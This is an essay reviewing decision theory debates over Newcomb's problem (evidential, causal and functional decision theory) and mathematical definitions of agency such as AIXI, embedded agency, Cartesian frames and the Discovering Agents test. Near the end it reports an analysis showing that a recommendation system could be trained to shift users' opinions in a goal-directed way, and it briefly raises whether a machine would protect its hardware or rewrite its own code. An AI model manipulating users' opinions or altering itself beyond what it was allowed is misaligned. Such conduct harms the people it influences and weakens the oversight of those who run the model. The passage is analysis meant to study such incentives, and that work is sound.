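The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem in about 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with these numbers. Lena faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time in such cases has already predicted her choice. He put the million in box B if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. He has now gone away, and Lena only wants as much money as possible.

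One argument compares expected values. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right about her, whichever option she takes. Then:

- Taking box B alone is worth 1,000,000p.
- Taking both is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p.

With p = 0.99, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The two are equal when p = 0.5005, so Lena should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

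The other argument doesn't depend on his accuracy. Nothing Lena does now can change what is in box B. If the million is there, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, taking both leaves her $1,000 better off. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is better in every possible state of the world, so taking both boxes dominates taking one.

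Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which answer it is.

### Savage's states and Jeffrey's propositions

Leonard Savage published the framework that most economists use in 1954. He separated acts, which the agent chooses, from states of the world, which she doesn't. She gives each state one probability, which stays the same whichever act she is considering. If the states are the contents of box B, the problem looks like this:

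| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In this table, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever probability Lena gives to a full box, so a theorist who draws it has already decided that she should take both.

In 1975 the political scientist Steven Brams proposed different states, based on whether the predictor is right:

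| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row dominates the other, and a probability of 0.99 for the first column gives the answer that Lena should take one box.

Savage's method makes sense only if the states do not depend on the acts. Otherwise a student could list "I pass" and "I fail" as her states, notice that in either one she would rather have spent the evening at the cinema, and conclude that she should never study. But "depend" can refer to causation or to correlation. The first table's states, whether box B is full or empty, do not depend causally on what Lena does, but they are strongly correlated with it. The second table's states, whether the prediction is right or wrong, are not correlated with what she does, because the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time both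 about people who take one box and about people who take both. They do depend causally on what she does, because if box B is full, she makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. So the first table meets the requirement if "depend" refers to causation, and the second meets it if "depend" refers to correlation. Someone has to choose between these readings before the framework gives any answer.

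Jeffrey and Bolker's theory assigns utilities to propositions and does not separate acts from states. "I take one box" is a proposition, and Lena values it by asking what else is likely to be true if it is. If she takes one box, box B is full with probability 0.99, so the proposition is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. "I take both" is worth $11,000. This calculation treats her act as evidence about box B, and it would give the same result if her act filled the box. Two-boxers think the answer depends on whether her act fills the box or is only evidence that it is full, but the basic theory cannot express that difference. Jeffrey later added the condition that a rational choice must still look best to someone who assumes she has settled on it, and under that condition Lena takes both boxes.

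### Three decision theories

Philosophers have built rival theories on these ideas. All of them tell an agent to maximise expected utility, so they can share one formula:

EU(a) = P(a ↪ o₁)U(o₁) + P(a ↪ o₂)U(o₂) + …

Here P(a ↪ o) is the probability of outcome o in the hypothetical situation in which the agent does a. The theories differ over how to construct that situation:

- Evidential decision theory: suppose you learn that you do a, and use the ordinary conditional probability of o given a.
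- Causal decision theory: change your act to a, change whatever the act causes, and leave everything else as it is. Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation includes an operation, written do(a), for this kind of change.
- Functional decision theory: suppose that your decision procedure gives the output a, and change everything that depends on that output, including other people's accurate predictions of it.

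Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed the third theory, explain it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. They argue that an accurate predictor has likewise worked out the result of Lena's reasoning, so she should not imagine her choice changing while his prediction stays the same. They call two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively dependent" on it.

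Suppose that Lena's character settles what she will do, that the predictor has studied her character, and that she starts out thinking there is an even chance that she is a one-boxer. All three theories can agree on these facts, but they give different values to her options:

| Theory | Chance that box B is full if she takes one / both | Value of taking one | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
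| Evidential | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | 0.5 / 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Functional | 0.99 / 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential and functional decision theory agree here but not everywhere. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking is harmless. Suppose a woman values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory, she should give up smoking if lighting a cigarette would raise her estimate of her chance of cancer by more than 0.1 percentage points, even though giving up would not lower her risk. Some evidential decision theorists reply that she already knows whether she loves smoking, so she learns nothing more from lighting up. Under causal and functional decision theory, she should smoke, because the lesion is not based on a prediction of her choice.

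Yudkowsky and Soares have an argument that a two-boxer can accept for treating Newcomb's problem differently from the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself before the prediction would gladly commit to taking one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill box B. She would not pay to be stopped from smoking. So even by her own standards, the predictor differs from the lesion. But it doesn't follow that she should take one box if she never had the chance to bind herself.

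The philosopher James Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both evidential and causal decision theory, and leaves open how an agent constructs the hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory differs from causal decision theory only in what Joyce left as a "free parameter". If so, the axioms of expected utility cannot favour one theory over the other. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, doubts that the theorem extends to their theory at all. As Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out, what a procedure outputs is a mathematical fact, so an agent who supposes a different output is supposing something impossible, and her probabilities may no longer be coherent. (Whether anyone can define such suppositions without circularity is a question for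 a later section.)

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends functional decision theory by arguing that if Lena and the predictor are subjunctively dependent, the answer "must be one-boxing". That is true if subjunctive dependence should guide her choice. A causal decision theorist can agree that the predictor has computed the same function as Lena and still deny that this matters now that he has gone.

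### Are there two problems?

People who take one box and people who take both may be answering different questions. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's story describes two incompatible games and that people disagree because they haven't noticed this. Newcomb, who often discussed the problem with Benford, said he would take only box B because there was no point in fighting a godlike being.

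Let y be Lena's choice and g the predictor's guess. Anyone can split the joint probability of the two in either of two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g given y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y given g) × P(g)

These are equal by the ordinary rules of probability. Wolpert and Benford turn each into a game by saying who controls which part.

In the first game, attributed to a player called Fearful, the predictor sets P(g given y), the probability of each guess given Lena's choice. He therefore decides how closely his guesses match her choices, and she can't interfere. Lena sets P(y), the probability of each choice. If the predictor is perfect, she gets $1 million by making it certain that she takes one box and $1,000 by making it certain that she takes both, so she should take one.

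In the second game, which they attribute to Realist, the predictor sets only P(g), the probability of each guess. Lena sets P(y given g), which must be the same whatever he guessed because she doesn't know the guess. She then gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Nobody can play both games at once if the predictor is better than chance and the player might choose either option. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each kind of choice, and Lena chooses by tossing a coin. In 1,000 rounds she takes one box 500 times and both boxes 500 times, and he correctly predicts 495 of each. So when he has guessed "one box", she takes one box 99 per cent of the time, and when he has guessed "both", she takes one box 1 per cent of the time. In Realist's game both figures would have to be 50 per cent. In general, if the predictor's accuracy is α for each kind of choice and Lena gives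 some probability to each option, the two games are compatible only if α² = (1 − α)², so α must be 1/2.

Conversely, if Lena can take both boxes three quarters of the time whatever the predictor has guessed, he can't be right more than three quarters of the time. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed", and that it has a single correct answer once someone specifies which game Lena is playing.

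Wolpert and Benford's mathematics does not refer to time, so the "prediction" could come after the choice. Fearful would then worry that the other player can see what he chose, and Realist would assume that he can hide it completely. Wolpert and Benford think this makes the difference between Fearful's and Realist's assumptions much starker.

Philosophers who later took up this approach offered a correction to the proof. Their version derives the contradiction from the assumption that a two-boxer treats her choice as independent of the prediction, so that P(y given g) = P(y). It follows that P(g given y) = P(g), so the guesses can't track the choices, whereas one-boxers assume that they do. The algebra is correct, but most two-boxers never assumed this kind of independence. They think Lena's choice is causally independent of the prediction, which still allows the two to be correlated. A falling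 barometer does not cause a storm, but the two are correlated because low air pressure causes both. A causal decision theorist can say the same about the prediction and the choice, and accept that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

Another critic, commenting online, made the related complaint that both games leave out the most natural reading of the story, in which something about Lena, such as her character or way of reasoning, explains both her choice and the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the problem this way for all three theories. Once we specify this common cause, as in the example with the even chance, it is clear what causes what. The theories still disagree, because a causal decision theorist imagines changing only the act, while a functional decision theorist imagines changing the reasoning that produced it.

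Wolpert and Benford could answer that this only moves the ambiguity, since nobody has yet said whether Lena controls her act or her way of reasoning. They are right that the story leaves this open. But people on both sides can see exactly where they differ and still think the other side is wrong, so careless definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Posing the question "properly" in Wolpert and Benford's sense would require taking a side first.

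### Which problems are a fair test?

One-boxers often point out that they get rich. People who took one box when facing Newcomb's predictor would leave with $990,000 on average, while those who took both would leave with $11,000. Both sides accept these figures. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that one can invent a situation to reward any sort of irrationality.

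Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this reply with someone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but its followers would do very well if a predictor gave a million dollars to them and nothing to anyone else. Nobody thinks this is a reason to choose alphabetically, so we have to exclude problems like this one when we use success to test a decision theory.

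Some defenders of functional decision theory propose to judge theories only on "fair" problems. Informally, a problem is fair if payoffs depend on what an agent chooses and not on how she chooses it. The alphabet problem is unfair because someone who picks the same option for a different reason gets nothing. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor will fill the box for anyone who will take one box, whatever their reason. They say they know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. They also argue that "the predictor rewards irrationality" would beg the question as a free-standing argument against their theory, because the two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational.

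That last point is correct, but the same test is a problem for the fair class. Schwarz objects that "depends on what the agent chooses" means something different in each theory. Evidential decision theorists can read it as evidential dependence, and by that standard their theory will often do best. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because Lena's payoff depends partly on what is in box B, which she can't control. If we admit payoffs that depend on predicted choices, functional decision theory beats causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. If we exclude them, that win no longer counts, and causal decision theory keeps its advantage over evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent, non-question-begging criterion by which functional decision theory always wins.

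Yudkowsky and Soares saw part of the problem. They describe a game in which someone owns a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The game seems to pass the test because payoffs depend only on what each player does, but it is obviously unfair to Fiona, who always loses while other agents may win. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, a causal decision theorist, in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, and they list a formal definition of fairness among the things their theory still needs.

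Chris Leong, who had argued that researchers should examine their philosophical assumptions before turning to mathematics, asked how to decide which class of problems a decision theory should handle as well as possible. His test case was a predictor with limited computing power, which can predict simple agents but may make mistakes about complicated ones. The predictor tries to respond only to an agent's choices, but its accuracy depends on how the agent reasons.

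Another commenter described a similar difficulty in a simple bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A woman plays against a machine that can predict her perfectly. She writes 9 because she knows the machine will foresee this and that its best response is to write 1. The machine gets less because it is good at predicting. Although the payoffs depend only on the two numbers, she wrote 9 only because of how the machine decides.

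One participant had found three mathematical classes of fair problem for a close relative of functional decision theory, but none of them covered the limited predictor problem or ordinary computer programs. Someone else suggested repeating the limited predictor's game many times, so that the predictor can learn what the agent does. The agent's inner workings would then stop mattering, and the game would look fair. So whether a problem counts as fair can depend on how many times it is repeated.

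### Better at what?

Even if everyone agreed on the list of problems, they would still have to agree on how to score them. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at picking victims who will pay, and the victim will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be "insane" not to pay. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

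People who pay the blackmailer do far better if we score only those who have received the letter, but people who refuse do better if we also count everyone who never gets one. Schwarz thinks the first score is a somewhat better test of a decision theory, but accepts that he can't prove it. He says that neither side in his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares about blackmail can establish its judgement "from neutral premises".

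Schwarz adds that the second kind of score is advice to an engineer building an agent, and that the engineer has other ways to get the same behaviour. The engineer could build a causal decision theorist who is too proud to pay blackmailers, or one who cares what happens to other people. So functional decision theory is the best design only if we hold fixed what the agent wants.

He also describes a case in which he thinks functional decision theory does worse by any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory implied that people in this position should not have children, he would probably never have been born, so it implies that he should have them and be miserable. A defender of the theory replied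 that the case is unfair unless everyone's father followed the same theory as his child. In that version, a causal decision theorist's father would have remained childless, so there would be no happy son to compare with the miserable one. Whether functional decision theory then does better depends again on whether we count people who never get to make the choice.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposed that any plausible theory should tell you to choose the option that gives you most when you know exactly what each option will give you. He then described a case in which functional decision theory violates this principle. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago wrote in a note that she put the bomb in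 the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and burn. This is sensible if you judge the policy before the prediction is made. Taking the left box saves you $100 almost every time and burns you once in 10²⁴ times, so the policy is worth it unless you value avoiding that death at more than about $10²⁶. Defenders of the theory judge the case this way, and they object that MacAskill's case would be impossible without the tiny chance of error. But you can see the bomb when you choose, and MacAskill's principle gives a reason to take the right box that most people would accept without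 having heard of Newcomb's problem, so he isn't assuming his conclusion. A functional decision theorist will still reject the principle, because following it means ignoring how your choice was connected with the prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case against causal decision theory. In their example, Death can predict perfectly whether a man will spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting in that city. For a dollar, the man can buy a random coin that even Death can't predict, giving him an even chance of surviving. If he is a causal decision theorist, he holds Death's location fixed when he compares the cities. Whatever he believes about that location, at least one city then seems to give him an even chance or better, so he won't buy the coin, even though he fully expects to die without it. The argument relies on the man's own beliefs and wishes, so it does not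 seem to favour functional decision theory from the start. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists do not agree that their theory goes wrong in such cases.

MacAskill also doubts that functional decision theory supports taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at Lena's nationality. The predictor can still do better than chance without running anything like her decision procedure, so a functional decision theorist should treat the link between her choice and the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since people who favour taking one box do not usually care how the predictor makes his prediction.

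Even if the predictor simulates Lena, we still need a criterion for what counts as running the same procedure. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that puts a minus sign before positive answers and leaves it off negative ones. The two compute the same function if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. He thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right, and therefore nothing determines what Lena should do. One reply is that the procedures are relevantly alike if she can work out one result from the other, which she can in either notation. That seems a good reply about calculators, but it brings back the problem about nationality, because she can also infer something about the prediction from being Scottish.

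### The latest exchange

In 2026 a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism. One of his examples was "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a second predictor gives you a million dollars if he thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. A functional decision theorist would take one box in the original, so she gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's Revenge, while a causal decision theorist gets $1,001,000. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defended the fair class in reply.

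According to the reply, the example works only if somebody deceives the agent. The second predictor must simulate her, and the simulated agent must believe she is facing the original problem. If she knew that her answer might be used for the Revenge, she too would take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. If we allow deception, anyone can construct "Newcomb's Apology", in which the second predictor pays a million dollars to people who would take one box in the original. The functional decision theorist then gets $1,001,000 and the causal decision theorist gets $1,000. If we give the two problems equal weight, they cancel out, as do prizes for belonging to one school of decision theory or the other. That leaves the fair problems, and functional decision theory wins many of those.

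Equal weights are a further assumption, though a reasonable one for problems that nobody expects to meet. The stronger part of the defence is that Newcomb's problem is not cancelled by its mirror image, in which the predictor fills box B only if he expects Lena to take both boxes. A causal decision theorist takes both and gets $1,001,000, but so does a functional decision theorist, because she adjusts to what the predictor rewards. Causal decision theory therefore gains no advantage in the mirror image to offset its loss in the original. This is a real difference between the theories, and someone designing a machine that other machines will try to predict has reason to care about it.

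It does not answer the objection about what "fair" means. One commenter argued that Newcomb's problem is plainly unfair because "useful" is a causal notion, so the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option in their situation. Another set out the three classes of problem that Schwarz's objection suggests, in which payoffs depend on the agent's choice causally, evidentially or logically, and thought each theory's supporters could reasonably call their own class the fair one. A third observed that every decision theory is best by its own measure of expected utility.

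There was also disagreement about whether causal decision theorists lose under the essay's own assumptions. If the predictor works by simulating Lena perfectly, she can't tell whether she is the real Lena or the simulation. Suppose she gives each an even chance, and either way wants the real Lena to have the money. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in box B. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Under causal decision theory, taking one box is then better by 1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $499,500. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so he knows he isn't one. He adds that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about anyone else's money. So causal decision theory can recommend either one box or two, depending on how we describe the predictor's method and what we assume Lena cares about.

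The essay's most realistic example is a traveller dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him once they arrive. Under causal and evidential decision theory, she would have no reason to pay once she was safe, so a driver who could tell this would leave her there. Under functional decision theory she should pay, so he would take her. A commenter objected that a human driver reads the traveller's face rather than running her decision procedure, so strictly a functional decision theorist would not pay either. The commenter thought that many people who like the theory rely more on its spirit than on anything its inventors have formalised.

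One participant suggested that the two sides are asking different questions. Causal decision theorists ask which act is most rational in a given situation, and functional decision theorists ask which procedure is most rational across all situations. MacAskill had made a similar distinction between judging acts, agents and procedures, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are answering a different question, because they think the rational act is the one that the best procedure would produce. Schwarz and MacAskill reject this bridge assumption. A two-boxer can agree that Lena would have done well to become the sort of person who takes one box, and still think she should take both now that the predictor has gone.

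## Do mathematical definitions of agency find agents or presuppose them?

The argument over Newcomb's problem was partly about whether Lena controls only her own act or also anything else that runs the same reasoning. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary around an agent. Anyone who defines agency mathematically has to draw that boundary, choose which variables to include and say what counts as having a goal. Mathematical definitions of agency therefore presuppose part of what people use them to find, though some presuppose much more than others. Some let us describe anything as an agent, while others require an experimenter to change something and see how the system responds, so the result can still be surprising.

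A thermostat makes a good test case. Suppose it turns a heater on when the room is below 20°C and turns it off otherwise.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. At each step it chooses an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every program q that could be producing what it sees. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and gives observations and rewards as output:

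o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ = U(q, a₁ … aₘ)

Here U is a universal computer, which can run any program. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff induction does. It discards programs that contradict its observations and picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the remaining programs. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called this a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, although no computer can run AIXI exactly.

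The actions in this formula come from outside the program. AIXI can predict what the world will do if it presses a button, but not whether pressing the button will change how it makes its next decision, because none of its programs contains the thing that decides. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare AIXI to Alexei, a video game player who sees the screen, presses buttons and never has to think about his own brain. Their other character, Emmy, is playing real life. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, is made of the same material as everything else, and can alter her own mind. AIXI could not appear in any of the possible worlds it considers, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

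Demski and Garrabrant think it is unclear what it means for Emmy to choose the best action, when she will take only one and that is simply a fact about her world. They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take a $5 note or a $10 note, wants as much money as possible and knows its own program. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider this statement:

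- If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.

Suppose that a proof of the statement exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. The logician Martin Löb proved that anyone who can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

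Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't reliably help. If an agent is certain that it will go left, the probability of anything given that it goes right is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If the agent instead allows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, it will expect going right to be a disaster, because it would go right only if it were malfunctioning. It may then go left for that reason alone. AIXI avoids these difficulties because its model contains nothing about what it will do.

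A defender of AIXI can say that every theory simplifies. Treating the player as separate from the game is accurate enough for a chess program. Demski and Garrabrant agree that AIXI helps us understand agents like Alexei well, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. Their objection matters most when someone uses AIXI to predict whether a machine would protect its hardware or rewrite its own code, because AIXI leaves out both. Some theorists are trying to add them. In "Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence" (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory behind AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe.

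### Drawing the boundary

Instead of assuming one boundary, a theorist can compare several. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a mathematical object for doing this. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives an outcome in a set W for each pair. For the thermostat it might look like this:

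| | Window shut | Window open |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 22°C | 17°C |
| Heater off | 16°C | 10°C |

The rows are the agent's options, so the thermostat is the agent and the householder who opens the window is part of its environment. If we swap the rows and columns, so that the window settings become the rows, the householder is the agent and the thermostat is part of her environment. We could also treat the two as one agent with four options, in a table with four rows and one column. All three tables contain the same four temperatures, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one.

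The frame also depends on which differences W records. If W records only whether the pipes froze, and they never do, all four entries are the same. Garrabrant and colleagues usually treat identical rows as a single act, so the thermostat would have only one option. How outcomes are individuated matters again here, because it determines how many choices an agent has.

We can't use a Cartesian frame to determine whether the thermostat is an agent, because using one means assuming from the start that an agent can freely choose among its options. The table lists leaving the heater off in a cold room as an option, although the thermostat never does this. Garrabrant and colleagues use frames mainly to relate different divisions of the same world, such as a company and its sales department, or one person before and after she makes a commitment. Having to choose the boundary explicitly is an advantage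 for that purpose.

Other researchers hope to find the boundary in the statistics of the world. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around a system if, once we know their values, the inside of the system tells us nothing more about the outside:

P(outside given blanket and inside) = P(outside given blanket)

The thermostat's sensor reading and its signal to the heater could form a Markov blanket around its circuits. If we know both, we can learn nothing more about the room from the state of the circuits. Judea Pearl introduced the term for reasoning about networks of variables. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses it in his free energy principle to separate an organism from its surroundings, and he interprets the states inside the blanket as encoding beliefs about those outside.

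In "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued that Friston and his followers had conflated two kinds of Markov blanket. Pearl's is a feature of a model, whereas Friston's is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and the world. Every variable in one of Pearl's networks has a blanket, consisting of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, so even a storm has one in a model of the weather. Adding a variable to the model can also change which variables make up a blanket. Someone who says that a particular blanket marks the edge of an agent therefore needs a further reason.

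Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston defended the free energy principle in "On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy" (2022). They argued that it is a way of modelling things that look as if they model their surroundings, so using it does not confuse a model with reality. This answers the charge of confusion, but if the Markov blanket is part of a useful description, the boundary it marks can't simply be discovered. Someone has to say what makes one description more useful than another.

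### Does agency depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of four things that someone has to settle before asking whether a system is an agent. They take four properties of agency from work in philosophy and biology, and claim that each requires a prior commitment:

- Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings. This requires a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what she is doing with it.
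- Source of action: the system acts, as a bird does when it flaps its wings, and is not just pushed around, like a wall hit by a wrecking ball. This requires a choice of the variables in a causal model.
- Normativity: the system has a goal. This requires a rule for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, since we could credit even a rock with the goal of rolling downhill.
- Adaptivity: the system's inputs affect what it does. This requires a decision about which changes in behaviour count.

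Abel and colleagues call the four commitments together a reference frame. In one frame, the thermostat consists of the sensor and switch, any change in its output counts as adaptation, and a goal is meaningful if it helps us predict what the system does. The thermostat is then an agent, with the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. In another frame, only a change in the rule the thermostat follows counts as adaptation, so it is not an agent, because its rule never changes.

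These examples show that "Is it an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies the details. Abel and colleagues go further and call the commitments arbitrary, which doesn't follow. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, but her speed isn't arbitrary, because physicists have exact rules for converting one description into the other. Nobody has such rules for agency yet. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work.

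They also leave open how to choose a frame. One candidate is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we adopt the "intentional stance", treating something as having beliefs and desires, when this helps us predict what it does. If some frames are better for prediction than others, agency can depend on the frame without all frames being equally good. A frame in which a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Redrawing the boundary so that a dangerous machine no longer counted as an agent also wouldn't make it safer, because it would behave just as before.

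### Would it act differently in a different world?

For source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on earlier work that makes agency testable by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, it passes the test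 for agency. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it does not adapt when someone fits a wider pipe.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by giving it cheese equally often wherever it ends up, and then making the ice more slippery. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions their procedure labels every decision and every goal correctly. One assumption is that agents always choose optimally, whatever the experimenters change. Another is that only decisions respond in the way the test detects. The theorem can't show that everything that passes the test is an agent, because this second assumption already rules out exceptions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that under weaker assumptions the procedure may mislabel some things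 as decisions. The definition is still informative about particular systems, since no assumption in the proof determines whether a given mouse will switch sides.

To test the thermostat, we replace the heater with a cooler. When the room is cold, the thermostat still turns the machine on, which makes the room colder, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer changes.

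The definition is harder to apply to modern language models. If someone tells a model that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other one without further training. We could describe this as adapting its policy or as applying a fixed policy to a new input, and whether the model counts as an agent under the definition depends on which description we use.

The test also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they leave the cheese out of the mouse's world, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. If they leave out a decision, the procedure labels the effects of that decision as decisions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a choice of variables is a kind of frame. In one of their examples, one component of a learning system estimates how good each action is and another acts on the estimates. A detailed model of this system contains two agents,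 and a coarser model, which they also consider accurate, contains one.

These choices can affect whether a system is judged safe. Researchers including Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had proposed training a recommendation system on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions. They argued from a diagram that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues observed that developers would probably build the user model from past clicks. If so, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and training would produce a different policy. On this reading, the system does influence people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram was consistent with both readings, and the more detailed formalism distinguished them.

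Kenton announced the work in a forum post, also called *Discovering Agents* (2022), and the researcher Ryan Carey questioned whether anyone could apply it to a physical system. The test requires us to separate a system's policy from what it responds to. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant fights because something inside it represents a wish to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers.

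One of the paper's authors replied that the division comes naturally when a situation repeats, because the mouse's policy stays fixed within a round and can change between rounds. The author also said that a reflex comes from a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. This is consistent, but it makes evolution an agent, which would lead many people to doubt the definition. Roman Leventov argued in the *Discovering Agents* discussion on LessWrong that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so the division may not hold for them. He also argued that a supposed mechanism exists only in the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it or observe it separately from its effects.

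The author accepted that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and said that the approach is mainly valuable for making philosophical arguments precise. A co-author expected that choosing coarser variables could change the number of agents in a system but not whether the system has any agency, but had no results to show this. Proving this for a broad class of systems would be a good answer to the charge that the choice of variables decides everything.

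### Goals and beliefs for any process

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a system, given everything it would do in response to any inputs. They note that some writers count thermostats as agents, while others say that thermostats only behave as if they were agents. Their theory concerns "as-if" agency, so it can stay neutral between these views, and they don't try to separate real agents from everything else.

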